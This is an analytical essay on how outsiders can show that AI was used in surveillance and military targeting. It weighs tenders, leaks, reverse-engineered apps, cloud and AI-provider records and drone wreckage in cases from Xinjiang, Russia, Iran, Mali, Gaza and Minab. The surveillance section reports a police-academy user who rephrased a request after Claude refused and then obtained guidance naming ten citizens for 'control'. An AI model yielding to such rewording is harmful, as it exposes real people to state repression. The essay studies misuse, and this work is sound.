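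OpenAI's June 2026 report is a harder test, because it partly concerns criticism of the data centres that OpenAI depends on. It describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both likely from China. The first generated comments and comic strips about AI raising household electricity bills, and apparently fake accounts posted them on X. OpenAI thought the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and asked ChatGPT for cartoons that showed President Trump but not Xi Jinping. OpenAI could not establish which institution these operators worked for.

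OpenAI called the debate over data centres legitimate and acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing concerns, although a company in its position could be tempted to suggest that the opposition is foreign propaganda. It gave the second campaign Category 1, the lowest rating, and found no evidence that either campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. These findings limit how much the report can help OpenAI. The company's interest is clearer in the report's framing of data centres as a foundation of American leadership and "democratic AI", which is a political view that the account records cannot prove.

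The report also describes X accounts that, according to OpenAI, falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been compromised. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI linked them to the second campaign by their public behaviour: they reposted its posts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted the tweet dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them without relying on OpenAI's assessment.

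This is reasonable evidence that the accounts were fake and connected, and outsiders could in principle have checked it while the posts were still online. The report includes screenshots of some accounts but no list from which to reconstruct the network. The accusation that user data had been compromised could be true even if the accounts making it were fake, and the report offers only OpenAI's own denial against it.

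## Showing that AI is used in a surveillance system

Text detectors, watermark checks and searches for coordination all start from a post, an article or a picture that outsiders can see. Influence operations have to publish such material, but surveillance systems don't. When a police unit has a language model summarise a dissident's messages, the summary goes to a supervisor and then into a file. The dissident may notice only a visit from the police, which would look the same if officers had read every message themselves.

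Investigators can't learn much from the choice of targets either. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) cites Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target. If so, a list of people under surveillance would look much the same with or without AI. Investigators therefore depend on documents, software and company records, and nobody has measured how often these lead to wrong conclusions.

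### Four stages from advertisement to use

Suppose the police in the Lakeside Courier's town want to track opponents of the lithium mine. A vendor advertises software that "finds agitators with AI". Programmers get it working on invented names, and six months later they connect it to the town's number-plate cameras. In the spring it produces a report on a retired teacher who spoke at three public meetings. A newspaper could run the headline "Police use AI to monitor mine opponents" at any of these stages, but it would be accurate only after the software had produced the report on the teacher.

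| Stage | What has happened | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised | A company has offered the system, or an agency has asked for one | Brochures, patents, tenders |
| Built | Working software exists | Source code, test records, the developers' prompts |
| Deployed | The agency runs it on real data | Installation records, a live database, the app officers carry |
| Used on a named person | The system has produced a result about a particular person | A dossier, a search log, a court file |

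Even the last stage does not show that anyone acted on the result. The police may never have opened the report on the teacher.

Investigators also need to establish what the AI did. If a model only helped to write the software or the sales material, the finished system may contain no AI. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an operator aligned with the Chinese government that used Claude to draft bids and brochures for surveillance platforms. This use of Claude does not show what the platforms contained.

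### Tenders and brochures

Purchasing records are often public. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) mentions a $200,000 contract for a "Holistic Personnel Archive System" that police in Shanghai's Putuo district awarded in 2025. Six years earlier, the technology company Hisense had filed a patent for mapping the relationships of people involved in police cases from their travel, calls and vehicles. The contract is better evidence than the patent because it identifies a buyer and a price, while the patent shows that a company had the idea. But the contract does not show that anyone delivered a working system or that the system uses AI.

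Brochures give more detail about what a product is supposed to do, but vendors have a reason to exaggerate in them. *When your “friends” spy on you* (Rueckert, 2023) describes a confidential brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories found among leaked Colombian military files. It came from S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company. The services it advertised included fake accounts that would get into private WhatsApp and Telegram groups and collect lists of members. The customer could then move on to phishing and breaking into people's devices.

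The brochure shows only that S2T advertised these services. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T or to somebody acting for it. The user was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. Claude received about 25 posts at a time and had to return each author's location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, rural, clerical, military, youth or diaspora), with a confidence rating for each. The platform also produced briefings in formal Arabic that broke down opinion by Gulf nationality and recommended counternarratives. Separately, the user prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts.

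Anthropic considers this independent corroboration of the press investigation. That is fair for the profiling, because the brochure and the account records came from different sources and together show that somebody had built part of what S2T advertised. The evidence for the phishing and the device break-ins still comes from the brochure. Anthropic also drew on the brochure when it suggested that the fake accounts might help to win targets' trust. It found the platform in a pilot stage and had no evidence that anyone had used the later steps against real targets.

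### Leaked files

Internal files can show whether a project progressed after its contract was signed. In December 2025 hackers broke into Mikord, a software company in Kazan, and gave its documents to a group that helps Russians avoid conscription, which shared them with journalists. IStories' *AI at the (Federal Security) Service* (2026) used the documents to reconstruct a project called Pauk ("spider"). The intended user was almost certainly the Second Service of the FSB, the part of Russia's security service that suppresses political opposition.

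Officers there monitor the news and compile a daily digest for their superiors. Pauk would have collected the stories automatically and let officers ask a chatbot about past digests, as well as reports and scans from closed sources. An answer about a "person of interest" could have included a full name, date of birth, phone number and number plate. The planned model was Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The digests and closed material would have been stored on a network with no internet connection, so no AI company would have had prompts to search.

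There is good evidence that this was a real project. The contract named an FSB unit as the customer, and the tests were due to take place at the Second Service's address. The FSB had given Mikord real digests from January 2024 to June 2025, and Mikord tried a language model on those from June 2024. IStories also found Pauk's screen designs on the open internet, so anyone could compare them with the leaked description.

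The files also show that the project failed. In autumn 2025 a manager wrote in Mikord's task tracker that development had stopped, and a colleague replied "Goodbye, project…". A source told IStories that the company could not deliver, and *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) also reports that the FSB never received the system. Pauk was therefore partly built and never deployed. Someone who had only the contract, which gives a completion date of October 2026, would not have known this. They would also have misdated the start of the work, because the FSB unit signed the contract in May 2025, about a year after Mikord had begun.

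The Second Service did monitor news outlets daily, but the files don't show that it used a language model to do so. References in the digests indicate that it already filtered news with Kribrum, a Russian commercial service, and more than 550 of the digests' items came from independent outlets, many of them in exile.

Leaks from two Chinese companies show in more detail how such systems fit together. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) found that one of the companies, GoLaxy, collects social media data to profile people, then uses the profiles to engage them through AI personas. Unlike most surveillance, this leaves public traces, because the personas have to talk to their targets. The other company, Geedge Networks, sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, which filters China's internet. Its leaked files describe a way to combine people's internet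 traffic with their location.

Finding AI in a censorship system does not show that AI makes the decisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites leaked material on the censorship technology that China exports, which uses AI in several layers. But in Carnegie's account of Chinese censorship, AI tools do the first scan and human reviewers make the final judgement, especially in ambiguous cases.

### Exposed databases

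Some evidence comes from data accidentally left unsecured. The researcher behind the newsletter NetAskari found hundreds of gigabytes of data on an unsecured Chinese server linked to the search company Baidu. The China Media Project (2025) examined a small part of it. The data consisted of news articles and posts from 2024, each with the same instruction for a language model to act as an annotator for "public sentiment management" and sort the text into one of 38 categories. Military matters, social developments and current affairs had the highest priority. The instruction's stated purpose was "public opinion monitoring services", a Chinese industry that tracks online discussion for local governments and companies.

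This is direct evidence that somebody prepared a language model for monitoring work, because we can read the prompt itself. When the China Media Project gave Baidu's Ernie Bot the prompt and an article, the bot returned one of the categories in a format that other software can read. The test shows that the prompt works, but it does not identify which model the owner used, because many others could have followed the same prompt.

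The ownership of the data is much less certain. The China Media Project could not confirm that it came from Baidu, which also rents out servers to other companies. It still wrote that the data "strongly suggests" Baidu is automating the work of human reviewers. The data supports the narrower conclusion that an unknown organisation had built a tool for sorting real articles. The tool may have been in use, or its owner may have been labelling examples to train another model. The tool sorted texts by subject, and the published examples do not show that it produced a file on any author.

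The same researcher later opened an unsecured police dashboard that did contain files on people. According to Zheng, it was a demonstration version of a system for tracking foreigners, designed for the police in Zhangjiakou, a host city of the 2022 Winter Olympics. One tab listed almost every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021, with passport photographs, visa details and private phone numbers. Few investigators get to check such data firsthand, but the researcher found his own entry and could see that the details were right.

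The demonstration version held train carriage and seat numbers, and photographs from the face-recognition gates at local ski resorts, including some of the researcher's acquaintances who had skied there recently. It also drew diagrams of who knew whom, based on how often cameras had recorded people together. So somebody had built the system and loaded it with real records of identifiable people, at least some of them recent, whereas demonstrations usually run on invented data. Face recognition is a form of AI, but a seat number comes from an ordinary ticket database, and Zheng describes no language model in the system. It is unknown whether officers in Zhangjiakou used it. Zheng also claims that the authorities can "perfectly anticipate" a journalist's itinerary, but a demonstration version could not establish this.

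Leaks and unsecured servers also give outsiders a skewed sample. A surveillance agency with competent security staff would appear in neither.

### The Xinjiang policing app

The best-known outside investigation of a surveillance system began in early 2018, when Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of an app that police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, used to connect to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). The platform gathers data about people and flags those it rates as a possible threat. The region's authorities had subjected 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims to heightened repression. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes what was learned by reverse engineering the app, which means taking a finished program apart to work out what it does. The work took 14 months, and Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group Details How China Uses a Mobile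 App to Spy* names the German security company Cure53 as the partner.

The app has to show officers what to record and whom to investigate, so its screens and code reveal what the authorities consider suspicious. Human Rights Watch could therefore specify which kinds of behaviour and people the platform targeted. Police were carrying the app, which also places the system at the deployed stage, as a brochure listing the same things would not.

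The app connected to a central platform, however, and the calculation that flags somebody can take place there, where a person with a copy of the app cannot see it. That calculation could use a trained model or a list of fixed rules, and both would send the same alert to an officer's phone. The evidence for AI is stronger in the system's data collection, because SecurityWeek lists face-recognition cameras among the IJOP's sources, along with police checkpoints, bank records, home visits and devices that pick up phones' wifi signals.

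The app also does not show what happened to any one person. Human Rights Watch's earlier reporting found that the authorities detained some of the people the platform targeted and sent them to political education camps. Together, the app and this reporting provide evidence that the IJOP reached the last stage.

### Microsoft's review of Israeli military use of Azure

Governments often run their systems on rented computers, and the provider keeps records of what it sold. Microsoft examined such records twice in 2025, after reports about the Israeli military's use of its Azure cloud service in the war in Gaza. The first review drew on documents and interviews with dozens of employees. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It added that it could not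 see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. By 25 September the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including that Israel's Ministry of Defense used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had switched off specified storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry.

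No one investigating read what the ministry had stored. Smith, Microsoft's president, said that the company does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation, and that the review relied on financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. He said the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the matter in June 2026, says that the factual findings had not changed and that Covington and the outside technicians had not looked at the content either.

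Records like these can show which services a customer bought, how much it used and in which country, but they are poor evidence of purpose. If the Guardian's report was right, we would expect a large archive in the Netherlands, but a ministry has many other reasons to store a lot of data. The term "AI services" is even vaguer, because Microsoft also sells language translation to the ministry. The records do not show that a model processed any recorded calls. The review is therefore evidence that the ministry used storage and some AI, but the claim about mass surveillance depends on the Guardian's sources.

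The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticises the inquiry for never examining the data. But the rule that prevented this also protects a hospital or newspaper that keeps its files on Azure from being searched whenever someone makes an accusation. There may also have been little left to examine. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces the Guardian's finding that the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article.

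The two reviews also show that a negative finding can mean little. Microsoft found nothing in May, but four months later it had enough evidence to cut off a customer. In between, the Guardian supplied what Microsoft called "additional and precise allegations", so the second group of investigators knew which unit and what kind of data to look for.

### What Claude's account records showed

A model provider that reads a suspect account sees the kind of content that Microsoft did not open. For the surveillance cases in its September report, which date from January to July 2026, Anthropic had the instructions, the uploaded material and Claude's answers. Of the sources discussed here, only such account records routinely show a model being used on a particular person.

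#### Chinese "stability maintenance" units

"Stability maintenance" is the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Anthropic banned three accounts that did this work and linked them to city-level police and state security bodies. One belonged to a cyber police unit that used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. The unit tracked social media accounts including "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which collects protest footage from inside China. Another user, apparently a police academy student, asked for a weekly report, and Claude refused. When the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance naming ten private citizens for "control". Depending on the person, that meant stopping them from filing a petition, summoning them for a coercive talk, or watching their movements and communications.

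The third account belonged to a local state security bureau, which turned its daily routine into a manual for using AI. The bureau also asked for details of events abroad, including the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

These cases reach the last stage because Claude's answers assigned measures to people by name. The records do not show whether an officer summoned any of the ten, and a student's exercise may never have reached an officer. Anthropic also noticed that two of the three cases shared a commercial VPN exit point, which by itself is weak evidence of a connection because many customers use the same exit point.

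The ten people cannot find out that they were on the list unless somebody tells them. In *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital repression, called on AI companies to notify targets and preserve evidence. Their commentary takes every case from Anthropic's report, so it adds analysis but does not independently confirm the facts.

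Another Chinese operation in the report resembles the one behind the unsecured server. The user told Claude to act as a public opinion analyst for the government and had it score 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day by political sensitivity. Nobody could identify who was behind the server this specifically from its data, but in this case the investigators had an account as well as the prompt, and they could say with medium confidence that the user was a contractor with government clients.

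Summaries in provider reports need to be read as carefully as brochures. In its overview, Anthropic writes that a Chinese religious affairs unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, and other outlets repeated this. The case description covers one operator who used Claude to do the work of a team, on targets from Catholic cardinals to a teacher at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. Account records are good evidence of what that operator did, but much weaker evidence of how many people used to do the work.

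The clearest case of AI being used against individuals was an operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria. An operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to identify people who might be open to recruitment because they had money trouble or family still in Xinjiang, to write to them in Syrian dialect, and to translate their replies as they arrived. Unlike a brochure or dashboard, the replies show that the operator was using the model on real people at the time.

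#### Iran's "Arman" system

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it linked, with high confidence, to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies. Both units supplied information to a central case-management system called Arman. A person's file in Arman contained their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action".

One unit used Claude to build a web interface for Arman, working from the system's own source code. Having that code is strong evidence that the unit had inside access, and the units routinely logged what they collected in the system, which shows that Arman was deployed. But Anthropic does not describe any model running inside Arman, so calling it an AI surveillance system because Claude helped build its interface would go beyond the evidence.

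The same unit also used AI to analyze who was connected to whom in 155,216 tweets, and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. This amounts to using AI on identifiable targets. The unit also claims to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, but that figure doesn't show how many of the profiles involved Claude.

The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude to help build a Firefox extension that was disguised as a prayer-times tool and harvested the identities of social media users. A member of the unit deployed it on a large scale. The finished extension could run without an AI model. An outsider who reverse-engineered it, as Human Rights Watch did with the Xinjiang app, could show what data it stole but would probably find no sign that AI had helped write it.

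#### Mali's "Lakana 360"

In Mali, AI was used both to design a surveillance platform and as part of the platform itself. A consultant for the security authorities, whose work Axios described, used Claude to design Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. It covers all three of the country's mobile networks, with about 25 million SIM cards, and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards and flag people who use encryption. A language model writes a dossier on any phone number that an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but the consultant had the check for a court order removed from the component that writes the dossiers.

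Lakana 360 runs on the service's own premises and uses local models, which Anthropic does not name, rather than Claude. Banning the consultant's account stopped the consultant from using Claude to work on the software, but the platform kept running.

Anthropic states that the service deployed the platform but does not explain how it knows, and the account records would mainly show how the platform was designed. Anthropic also writes that the platform "monitors" 25 million SIM cards, but this is the number on the networks it covers, and how many people officers have looked up is unknown. Anthropic cites findings by the US State Department and Human Rights Watch that Mali's security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists, but it does not connect any of those cases to a dossier from Lakana 360. On the published evidence, the platform is deployed, and its use on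 a named person is likely but unproven. No AI company can now supply proof from its logs, so it would have to come from inside Mali, for example from a leaked dossier or an employee of one of the mobile operators.

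## Showing that AI is used in military targeting

A missile strike leaves much more public evidence than a surveillance file does, including wreckage, witnesses, satellite pictures and often video. Most of this evidence shows what hit a place and when. AI is more likely to have been used earlier, in choosing the target, and "AI targeting" can refer to three different claims about that choice.

| Claim | Example | Evidence that could show it |
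|---|---|---|
| Software helped to gather or rank targets | A program lists 500 buildings in order of importance | Official statements, contracts, leaked files, a provider's logs |
| A person relied on the software's recommendation | An officer approves the first 50 buildings without opening a recent photograph | Testimony, records of what the officer opened and for how long |
| A weapon chose its target unaided | A drone sent to an industrial district picks out a fuel tank | The drone's software and flight record, and proof that no operator was in contact |

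Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Analysts may independently check every building on a program's list, and a drone can identify a fuel tank even if no ranking software was used in the decision to send it.

### Why wreckage and strike patterns rarely settle the question

Missile fragments may identify the type of missile and the country that made it, but they can't show whether AI helped choose the target. If a missile destroys a warehouse, the fragments look the same whether an analyst studied the warehouse for a week or an officer approved it from a program's list in ten seconds, because in both cases the missile flew to coordinates that somebody entered.

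A fast pace of strikes is also weak evidence of AI use. In the war that began on 28 February 2026, American forces hit 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours, according to a report reprinted by Jewish World Review. Software makes such a pace easier, but so do the target lists that armed forces prepare years before a war.

Experts can disagree about what a video shows. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved and hit a pile of debris. This looks like a software fault, which Lancets reportedly had at the time, but a drone locks on after an operator has picked the target. The Lancet's maker also credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage thought a human had probably steered the final approach, according to *How Russia Is Building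 a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.

There was even less evidence for an earlier claim that Russia had used an AI weapon called the KUB-BLA in Ukraine. CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* found that nobody had provided evidence of AI targeting. The manufacturer, Kalashnikov, had boasted about the drone's use in the war without mentioning any such ability, which it would have had good reason to advertise.

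### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a weapon chose human targets by itself comes from two short passages in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, dated March 2021. The report describes fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, in which the UN-backed government drove back the forces of commander Khalifa Haftar. Government forces had the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes.

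*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross, reproduces the main passage from the panel's report. The panel wrote that convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other munitions. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

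News coverage went further. The Independent ran the headline "Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed to". Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) was more careful in its text and noted that it was unclear whether the attack had killed anyone.

Because the panel wrote "or", the passage does not establish whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone attacked any particular convoy. The statement about programming describes what the weapon could do. A Kargu-2 can also be flown by hand, as KPBS (2021) pointed out, so an operator may have picked every target. The panel also wrote that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties", but it attributed these to autonomous weapons and unmanned combat aircraft without separating the two.

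The two passages cite no flight record, operator's account or examination of the software from the attack. The UN declined to comment, according to a New York Times article in the AI Incident Database. The panel's report is good evidence that a weapon with an autonomous mode was probably present in Libya, but it does not show that anyone used that mode or that a Kargu-2 killed anyone.

### Captured drones in Ukraine

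Investigators in Ukraine have been able to take the weapons apart. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported the conclusions of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and a forensic team that examined wreckage from this and other strikes in the city. They believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it was meant to choose an exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks.

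Each of their findings rules out a different alternative.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody was steering by radio | The drone may have been flying to fixed coordinates |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run AI models | The drone could have analysed pictures in flight | What the software did with them |
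| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drone found its way by landmarks | Who or what chose the target |
| Code listing types of target, such as propane tanks | The drone could look for such objects | Whether it had picked one out before it crashed |

The computer is the weakest of these clues. CSIS reports that every mass-produced Molniya has basic machine vision, which, if the signal fails, keeps the drone on a target an operator has already selected. So even a Molniya with a human pilot would carry a camera and some kind of processor. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026) describes the Jetson Orin in a different weapon. The code is much better evidence, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates does not need a list of objects to recognise.

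Outsiders have confirmed only some of what was in the headlines. Reporters photographed the computers in two Molniyas that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the computer model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) noted that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Ukrainian officials described the code and the terrain pictures, which they could read because the computer was not encrypted. If they gave an independent laboratory a copy of the files, the laboratory could run the software on video of the petrol station and see what the software selects.

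The impact is also inconclusive, because the drone hit a wall on its way to the station. Even if the officials' account is entirely correct, people chose the petrol station and left the software to choose an object within it, so "guided entirely by AI" fairly describes the drone's final approach but not the decision to attack.

Investigators can learn more from a series of captured drones than from a single wreck. The V2U is another Russian attack drone with a Jetson Orin. UNITED24 Media reports that when Ukrainian intelligence examined it in 2025, operators could still take manual control through a mobile phone SIM card. According to CSIS, V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have piloted them in flight. The later drones also ran YOLOv5, a widely available program for recognising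 objects in pictures. This is strong evidence that the later V2U was designed to find targets without an operator, although Calibre Defence cautions that its ability to do so depends on how well its makers trained the model.

CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS treats this as autonomous group behaviour, but an operator could have redirected the drones, since V2Us captured in the following two months still had modems. CSIS infers that the drones coordinate by recognising markings painted on each other's wings, but says it cannot confirm this.

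Ukraine has also tested drones that select their own targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a report that some of them killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in 2024 after operators switched on a "Terminator mode". The report appeared two years after the test and remains unconfirmed.

### Testimony about "Lavender"

To find out how carefully officers checked a system's recommendations, investigators mostly need testimony from someone who was present, because hardware can't show this. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They described a system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, they said, it had marked as many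 as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether somebody is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

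The two accounts conflict mainly over what the software produced and how people used it, and less over whether software was involved. A database that combines sources could also calculate a score, so calling the system a database does not refute the officers. The officers' accounts of the 20-second check and the military's description of its rules could also both be true, because people under pressure do not always follow rules. But the two accounts directly contradict each other on whether the system tried to predict who was a militant.

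The officers had direct experience of the work, and several described the same practice, so their testimony is good evidence that some units relied heavily on the system. However, they were anonymous, all spoke to the same journalist, and could not speak for every unit or every month of the war. The military had an obvious interest in denying the claim and published no records to support its reply. A log of each person's score, the material an analyst opened and the time of approval would resolve most of the dispute.

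The officers also said that the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. If the sample contained 300 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 87% to 93% because of sampling error alone. The estimate also depends on whom the checkers counted as affiliated, and the army did not necessarily attack everyone who was marked.

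### The school in Minab

The best-documented case of 2026 is an American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on the first day of the war. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and other counts exceed 170. Most of the victims were children.

American officials have confirmed that they used AI in the campaign as a whole. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI systems sift large amounts of data in seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the systems. His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI helped with the initial screening of data. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials also said that the Pentagon had relied on the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, to identify top-priority targets and help choose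 weapons.

These statements show that software helped gather and rank targets in the campaign, but they are not about the school. Officials have been more specific about earlier strikes. After the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, calls this the first such public statement by the US military about individual strikes.

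Nearly all the information about the strike on the school itself comes from unnamed sources. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Futurism quotes the newspaper as reporting that officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and that investigators were examining whether an AI model was to blame. The officials who spoke to the newspaper still called the strike human error.

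Later reports disagree about how much the software mattered:

- In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blamed people. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, but reviewers who did not compare them with older pictures would have had little reason to doubt the outdated information.
- Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained repeated warnings to check old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
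- In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review who listed overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite pictures and staff cuts.
- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) has a headline that goes well beyond the Bloomberg investigation it is based on. The Pentagon had published no finding, and the officials listed AI as only one of the causes.

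These reports are also not fully independent, since several draw on people familiar with the same inquiry. They agree most on the outdated data, which would have misled a careful analyst as well as a computer program. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven passed the error on and people did not catch it. To show that relying on AI made the difference, an investigator would need evidence that analysts would have compared the pictures if Maven had not shown them the site. The reported staff cuts are another possible explanation, because a smaller team might have skipped the comparison even without Maven.

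Tomahawk missiles hit the school at coordinates that officers had created, and no source suggests that the weapon selected the target itself. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. His view fits the other evidence, but it is not the finding of an investigation.

Reports about the model involved also conflict. According to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command had used Claude for "target identification", among other tasks. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude was used extensively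 in Iran but had not drawn up lists of targets. None of these accounts connects Claude to the selection of the school.

The Pentagon's findings could resolve some of this. Members of Congress demanded their release in July. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the defence secretary's advisers had told staff to hold the document until after 3 November at the earliest, and it was still unpublished on 23 October. The most useful part would be the record of when Maven displayed the site, which warnings came with it, and what the person who approved it as a target had opened.

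### Weapons projects in a provider's logs

A provider can find military work in its logs long before investigators have any wreckage to examine. Anthropic describes several such projects in its September 2026 report. As with Mali's Lakana 360, the logs mainly show what people designed rather than how anyone later used it.

An account linked to Iran used Claude to compile targeting handbooks on American naval forces in the region. The handbooks drew on public sources and included identification codes that ships and aircraft broadcast, a list of websites that reveal naval movements, and a roster of American personnel taken from photo captions. The user also had Claude catalogue known security flaws in shipboard equipment. Claude therefore helped to gather targets, and Anthropic describes the result as targeting recommendations. Anthropic does not report that a military unit received a handbook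 or that anyone used one to attack a ship.

A user in China built about 16 software modules for jamming and suppressing an opponent's air defences, taking the software through 12 versions. It ranked radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability to determine which to suppress first. Midway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, Patriot missile batteries and major air bases. Anthropic assessed that the user was a defence researcher and linked them to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences. The choice of targets shows that the software was meant to plan for suppressing Taiwan's air defences, but the scenario was a simulation, and researchers also run such scenarios for studies and exercises. Anthropic reports no use of the software in an operation.

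The Russian project came closest to a weapon that chooses its own targets. A small team, probably freelancers, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a swarm of exploding drones. A small onboard language model was to decide whether to attack, observe or return. The design allowed the drones to select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team trained a recognition model on Ukrainian combat footage, sorted into "enemy" and "friendly", and repeatedly used a point in the Donetsk region as its demonstration target.

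Unlike the other two projects, this one had reached physical hardware. The team loaded code onto circuit boards and connected them to a simulation. This shows development and testing on components, but Anthropic does not report that a swarm flew or attacked anyone. The team claimed that Russia's defence ministry funded it, but Anthropic could not verify this.

Logs can occasionally show a field test as well. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software and test-fired a rocket, then returned within hours to ask why the test had failed. Anthropic had no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. The group might not have come back if the test had succeeded, so logs may be more likely to show failed tests than successful ones.

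### Models on classified and customer-controlled systems

Anthropic could read these conversations because the users connected to its own service. It does not have this access to the American military's classified systems. In February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the Department of War and other national security agencies used Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation. Such a statement, like a contract, shows that a model was available and broadly what it was used for, but not what it did before a particular strike.

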